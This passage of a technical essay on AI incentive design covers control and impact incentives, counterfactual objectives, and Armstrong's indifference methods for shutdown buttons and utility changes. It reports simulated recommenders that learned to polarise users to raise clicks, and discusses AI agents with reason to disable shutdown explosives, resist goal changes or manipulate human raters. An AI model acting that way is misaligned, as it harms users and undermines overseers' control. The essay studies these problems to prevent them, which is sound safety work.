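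In the 40% example, let the baseline policy be the longsword match for everyone, and let the distance be 1 if a player's ranking differs between the baseline and the agent's policy, and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy changes every player's ranking, so the expected distance is 1 and the agent has an impact incentive on $R$ for any threshold below 1, which testing for a control incentive could not show.

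The guarantee depends heavily on the baseline. If a company already showed everybody the mace and used that practice as the baseline, it would measure a distance of zero. The phrase "every optimal policy" also weakens the guarantee. In the flashy sword example, where the two matches tie, the agent has no impact incentive because showing the longsword is also optimal, but it may still distort every ranking.

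Carey intends impact incentives to cover both instrumental and incidental influence. In diagrams they always do, because if a path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility, both $X$ and the utility are downstream of the decision. A particular model can be an exception. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, $X$ copies the choice, and the utility is 1 whenever $X$ matches the choice. Every policy then earns 1, so any baseline we pick is optimal and there is no impact incentive. But overwriting $X$ with the other value would break the match and reduce the agent's utility, so the agent has a control incentive on $X$.

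Impact incentives capture part of Armstrong's worry. They show that rankings change, but don't distinguish an incidental change from one that the agent selects for. In the example with the plain and showy opponents, the agent with the correct model has an impact incentive for thresholds below 0.5, because it could optimally choose the plain opponent, who changes half of the rankings. The agent that relies on the replay has one for any threshold below 1, because the change is larger.

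Whether there is an impact incentive also depends on which objective the designer writes into the utility node. In the original mace game, knowledge has no effect on spending, and the correct score for the mace match is 5. A predictor that puts a weight of 0.4 on knowledge would score it at 11, the same figure as in the side-effect example. If the designer enters the intended objective, the two matches tie and there is no impact incentive, but if the designer enters the predictor's output, every optimal policy shows the mace and there is an impact incentive.

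Carey discusses a similar difficulty with an example he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a program that estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole program as an agent that seeks reward, it has a control incentive on the next state of its environment. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its effect on the next state counts as a side effect. Both models describe the same physical system, and Carey warns that the harmful influence may still be "finely-tuned" to the objective. The predictor that uses the replay is an example, because its estimates already include the gains from distorted rankings.

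*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that gives the same result as the control incentive. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. The path test for intention is identical to the one for control incentives. In the 40% example, guaranteeing that players overrate the mace after a longsword match would leave that match at 5, so the agent does not intend the distortion.

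In his thesis, Carey also concedes that the strength of these incentives is hard to measure. Calculating the strength of an impact incentive as defined would require comparing the same player's ranking after two different first matches, but each player has only one first match.

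## Ways to repair the objective and check the repair

A company that assigns first opponents at random can still compare the average player across groups. Such experiments are also the mildest repair for a counterfactual objective, because they change only the predictor's training data, not the score.

### Collecting the missing combinations

For the social media feed, showing each user a single post is enough, but Holtman objected that this wastes data. In his panda example, only the first of an average of 2.6 links is usable, so the designer discards about 62% of the observations. The loss grows with session length.

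Randomising the opponent doesn't help in the mace game, because every mace opponent changes both knowledge $K$ and ranking $R$. The designer needs an experiment that changes one without the other. Suppose 1,000 players have lost to a mace, and the game shows a random 100 of them an accurate comparison of the weapons, which restores the original ranking in 90. If spending depends only on rankings, those 100 players spend (90 × 5 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 6.5 coins on average, and the other 900 spend 20. The comparison lowered spending by 13.5 coins per player and corrected 90% of the rankings, so a distorted ranking accounts for 13.5 / 0.9 = 15 of the 20 coins, and the mace match should score the remaining 5.

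This calculation uses all 100 players, including the 10 who still overrate the mace. Using only the other 90 would bring back the problem of the artist, since people who change their minds easily may differ from people who don't. The estimate also assumes that the comparison affects spending only by correcting the ranking. If the comparison also annoys people into leaving the shop, the score will be too low. The company also has to run the manipulative match on some players to learn how to avoid it.

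An engineer can check for problems before deployment by refitting the predictor several times with different random starts and input scales. On the original mace records, rescaling alone moved the score of the mace match between 6.5 and 18.5. A spread that wide means the records don't determine the score. Agreement between the refits is weaker evidence that they do, because all the refits may rely on the same easily learned feature.

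### Holding the entangled variables together

If nobody can produce a player with mace knowledge and the original ranking, the designer can hold $K$ at its original value along with $R$. The question then becomes how much a player with a newcomer's knowledge and ranking would spend. Such players exist if some people visit the shop before their first match. Holtman drew this version of the game in his comment and thought it went some way towards solving the problem of improbable worlds.

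The drawback is that the system no longer gets credit for any effect that works through knowledge. In the version of the game where practice leads 40% of players to buy a mace, those purchases no longer count towards the score, even though the designer may not have objected to them. If the designer then notices the replay and freezes it too, the score counts even less of the opponent's effect. Holtman pointed out that continuing this way steadily weakens the system's ability to maximise purchases, and that a random number generator would be a simpler way to choose opponents.

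Choosing matches at random avoids favoring manipulative ones, but those that happen still influence newcomers. If half of the opponents carry a mace, half of the newcomers will still end up overrating it.

When every available match gets nearly the same score, the designer has in effect built the random number generator. When scores still differ, it is useful to compare two actions that should tie, such as choosing the plain or the showy mace opponent. Scores of 15.5 and 20 for these two would reveal a proxy that nobody had listed.

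### A random event in place of an opinion

Armstrong and Gorman suggest an alternative that avoids listing variables. The designer takes the counterfactual over a future random event that the agent's present decisions cannot affect. The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), in which a human guards an AI with explosives that the AI has a reason to disable.

One can picture the human's button as triggering a quantum measurement $X$, which sets off the explosives if the result is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. Let $E_1$ and $E_0$ be the sets of possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement and then have the result 1 or 0. Write $\bar u(E)$ for the average utility over such a set. The AI keeps its original utility $u$ in every world except those where the result is 1, which get

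$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - \bar u(E_1) + \bar u(E_0).$$

If the AI expects 10 units of utility after an explosion and 100 without one, the correction adds 90 to every world with an explosion. The AI then expects 100 either way, so it gains nothing by interfering with the explosives.

Armstrong's later post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, applies the same idea to an agent whose programmers will replace its utility function $v$ with another, $w$. At the moment of the change, the agent's overall utility becomes

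$$U = w + \mathbb{E}(v \mid v \to v) - \mathbb{E}(w \mid v \to w) + \text{past constants}.$$

The first expectation is what the agent would have achieved by its old standard if its goals had stayed the same. The second is what it now expects to achieve by the new one. If these are 30 and 50, the constant is −20 and the agent expects 30 whether or not the change happens, so it has no reason to resist or seek the change. Armstrong gives "stayed the same" a clear meaning by imagining a random process that leaves $v$ in place with probability $10^{-100}$ and otherwise replaces it. This makes the condition $v \to v$ possible, though it practically never occurs.

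Independence removes the difficulties of the mace game. Nothing that exists before the random event carries information about its result, so no variable can serve as a proxy for it. The worlds with each result also contain the same mixture of people and histories, so no group like the artists can mislead the agent. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an event whose result the AI merely didn't know, partly because an AI that worked out the result in advance might have to divide zero by zero. The formula in the 2021 post fails in the same way when no player has the specified combination.

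Even with independence, an agent cannot learn from records what follows an event with probability $10^{-100}$, so it needs a good model.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example with a more likely event. A robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving anyone else. It also loses 1 each time it asks for identification. A human checks one attendee in a hundred at random, and the robot loses 1 whenever the human has to correct a wristband. Half of the attendees are adults, and two thirds of people are the age they look. Giving everybody a wristband earns 0.99 per attendee, while giving one only to those who look old enough earns about 0.50.

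The repair is to count rewards only for attendees whom the human checks. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then acts as if a check were certain. For someone who looks old enough, giving a wristband is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and withholding it is worth 0. For someone who looks too young, giving one is worth −1/3 and withholding it is still worth 0. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

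Designers can route a shutdown signal through a random device or schedule random checks, but they have no device that resets a person's opinion without changing anything else about them. The closest equivalent in the game is the randomised weapon comparison, an experiment that relies on the same assumptions as before.

An agent that is indifferent to a shutdown signal has no reason to disable it, but it also has no reason to keep it working. Armstrong's theorem suggests that designers can test the correction by changing the probability of an explosion. If this changes the agent's decisions before the measurement, the correction has failed.

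### Deciding what else changes

Conditioning on the result of an independent random event gives the same answer as setting that result by hand, because no arrows lead into the event in the causal diagram. The two methods can give different answers when the variable is an opinion, and Armstrong's follow-up post, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, shows that setting the variable by hand has its own problems.

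A judge tells a juror to assume that the accused took no part in a brawl. The juror still remembers a journalist mentioning the brawl and the judge ordering everyone to disregard the remark. A conspiracy to frame the accused would explain both memories. But conspirators have little reason to frame a guilty man, so the juror would lean towards acquittal for a reason the judge never intended. The effect of the assumption also depends on the direction of causation. If the brawl was a gang initiation, it led to the accused's gang membership, so assuming away the brawl changes the membership too.

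Armstrong considers two alternatives. The first is a "closest world" counterfactual, which drops a few observations, such as the journalist's remark, to reach an ordinary world in which the assumption holds. This requires a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later. If the juror is an old friend of the accused and watched the brawl, too many observations would have to be dropped. For such cases, Armstrong suggests reasoning from the "closest model" in which the juror is not an expert on the case.

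In the mace game, the nearest ordinary world in which a player keeps the original ranking may be one where the player never saw a mace win. That player wouldn't have learned to use one either, so this reading leads back to holding both $K$ and $R$ fixed. The choice depends on whether the designer wants to permit the effects of practice. Armstrong concludes that pointing to a node and fixing its value does not define a counterfactual, and this applies to every repair that holds an opinion fixed.

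### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the 2020 proposal in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the environment into a robust state $S$, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate state $Z$, such as a user's political beliefs. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

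The agent maximises only the effects of its action that do not pass through $Z$. Given a default action $\bar a$ and a policy $\pi$ for its later decisions, the score of an action $a$ is, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the total reward that $a$ would bring if $Z$ developed as it would have under the default action. It is the nested counterfactual from the definition of a control incentive, now used as a target.

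Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to fill in the delicate state. A policy baseline simulates a policy that the designer trusts. A state baseline uses a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, and a fixed state keeps an earlier value. Beyond a single time step, the designer cannot identify the effects from experiments alone and needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

The smallest experiment in "Counterfactual Control Incentives" illustrates the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it checks the person's current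 position again before each decision.

That flexibility is less attractive when the delicate state is an opinion. After one match has distorted a player's ranking, the next decision starts from the distorted ranking, and the system may benefit from the distortion. Keeping the first ranking avoids this, but the model then goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a user who independently becomes interested in politics but keeps getting little political content because the system relies on an old model. They also ask how anyone could separate such natural changes from those the recommender caused.

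The larger experiment simulated a recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article over 2,000 steps. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. The researchers trained a population of neural networks and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. The path-specific objective changed the score used for this selection so that networks gained nothing from shifting users' preferences.

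Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Some drift remained in every case, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users came to like what they were shown.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a stability condition, which requires that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. They connect this condition to Armstrong and Gorman's post and give the example of a user who would find radicalising content most interesting even with their present views. They leave such side effects to future work, and note that a designer can prove a system unstable by example but has no general way to prove it stable.

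The experiments don't test the proxy failure. The simulator stores every user's preferences in a table, so the program can restore the original values and compute the clicks exactly. A company with only click records would have to learn that calculation. In the mace game, a path-specific objective with the longsword match as its default still requires an estimate of what someone who knows maces and holds the original ranking would spend. A predictor could still base that estimate on knowledge alone.

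### Penalising the influence itself

Designers who care about side effects can also measure the change in people's preferences and subtract it from the score. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) uses this approach. Carroll and colleagues argued that even short-sighted recommenders can cause harmful shifts. Their method learns from past interactions how users' preferences would change under a proposed policy, then keeps the system within a "trust region" of behaviour the designers believe is safe. In the paper's tests, systems that optimised for staying in this region avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

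Suppose the company in the game with the plain and showy opponents subtracts 14 coins times the share of rankings that a match changes.

| Match | Rankings changed | Real spending minus penalty | Correct score with original rankings minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Plain mace opponent | 50% | 8.5 | 4 |
| Showy mace opponent | 100% | 6 | −3 |

Penalising real spending makes the system switch from the showy opponent to the plain one, which still distorts half of the rankings. Combining the penalty with the counterfactual score makes the system choose the longsword. Used alone, a penalty on real spending would have to exceed 21 coins to have that effect.

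Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a drawback of this combination in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. The penalty puts the person's preferences back on a path to the score, so the agent again has a reason to control them. The agent may try to stop people from developing new interests because these would depart from the baseline. A path-specific objective alone gives no such reason, but it doesn't prevent echo chambers that arise as side effects.

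A designer can check a penalty by surveying a random sample of users after deployment and comparing the measured shift in their interests with the forecast. A smaller shift than the baseline would produce is also a warning sign. The survey may be a weak point, since an agent can gain from any change the survey misses.

### What simulated recommenders learned to do

Kasirzadeh and Evans provide an early demonstration of the behaviour these repairs are meant to prevent. In a simulation, they trained a Q-learning recommender on five kinds of user, with clicks as its reward. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own.

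With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which few clicked, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles to users it had made more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left centrists alone, since their preferences did not respond. The same pattern appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training set.

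A crude alternative policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most successful source. Manipulation therefore earned little extra reward, yet repeated training kept producing it. The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a program can find and use such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

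The definition of exploiting "user tampering" can serve as a test. A developer trains the system a second time in a simulation where recommendations don't affect later preferences, then compares the two policies. If the policies make different recommendations in the same situation, the original one depended on influencing the user. The test can miss side effects, because a policy that stays the same may still change people.

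Language models trained on human ratings raise the same issue. Ward and colleagues note that the incentive exists even in a single exchange, because the rater reads the answer before scoring it. A second model that warns the rater about errors may make manipulation harder, but neither it nor tools for inspecting the model's internal workings cut the path from the answer through the rater's preferences to the score. A path-specific objective would use the rating a person would have given if the answer hadn't influenced their preferences. To learn that rating from records, a developer would again need people who had read the answer and kept their original preferences.

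### A checklist for a counterfactual objective

1. Draw the score as the program computes it, with every input to the predictor, and run the path test on that diagram. A diagram of human behaviour alone would have missed the replay.
2. For each variable that the decision can affect, write down whether the score uses its original value or its new one. If the score averages over a variable, write down whose distribution it uses.
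3. Count the records for every combination that the score needs, and find out how those people came to have it. Ten artists are not a sample of a thousand players.
4. Estimate how often the system misreads the protected variable, since errors can restore a manipulative score even when every combination occurs.
5. Refit the predictor with different starts and scales, and see whether the preferred action changes.
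6. Score pairs of actions that differ only in how much they change the protected variable. The scores should tie.
7. After deployment, measure the protected variable itself and compare it with a baseline chosen in advance. Include a group that receives random actions, to separate the effect of the system's choices from the effect of any exposure at all.
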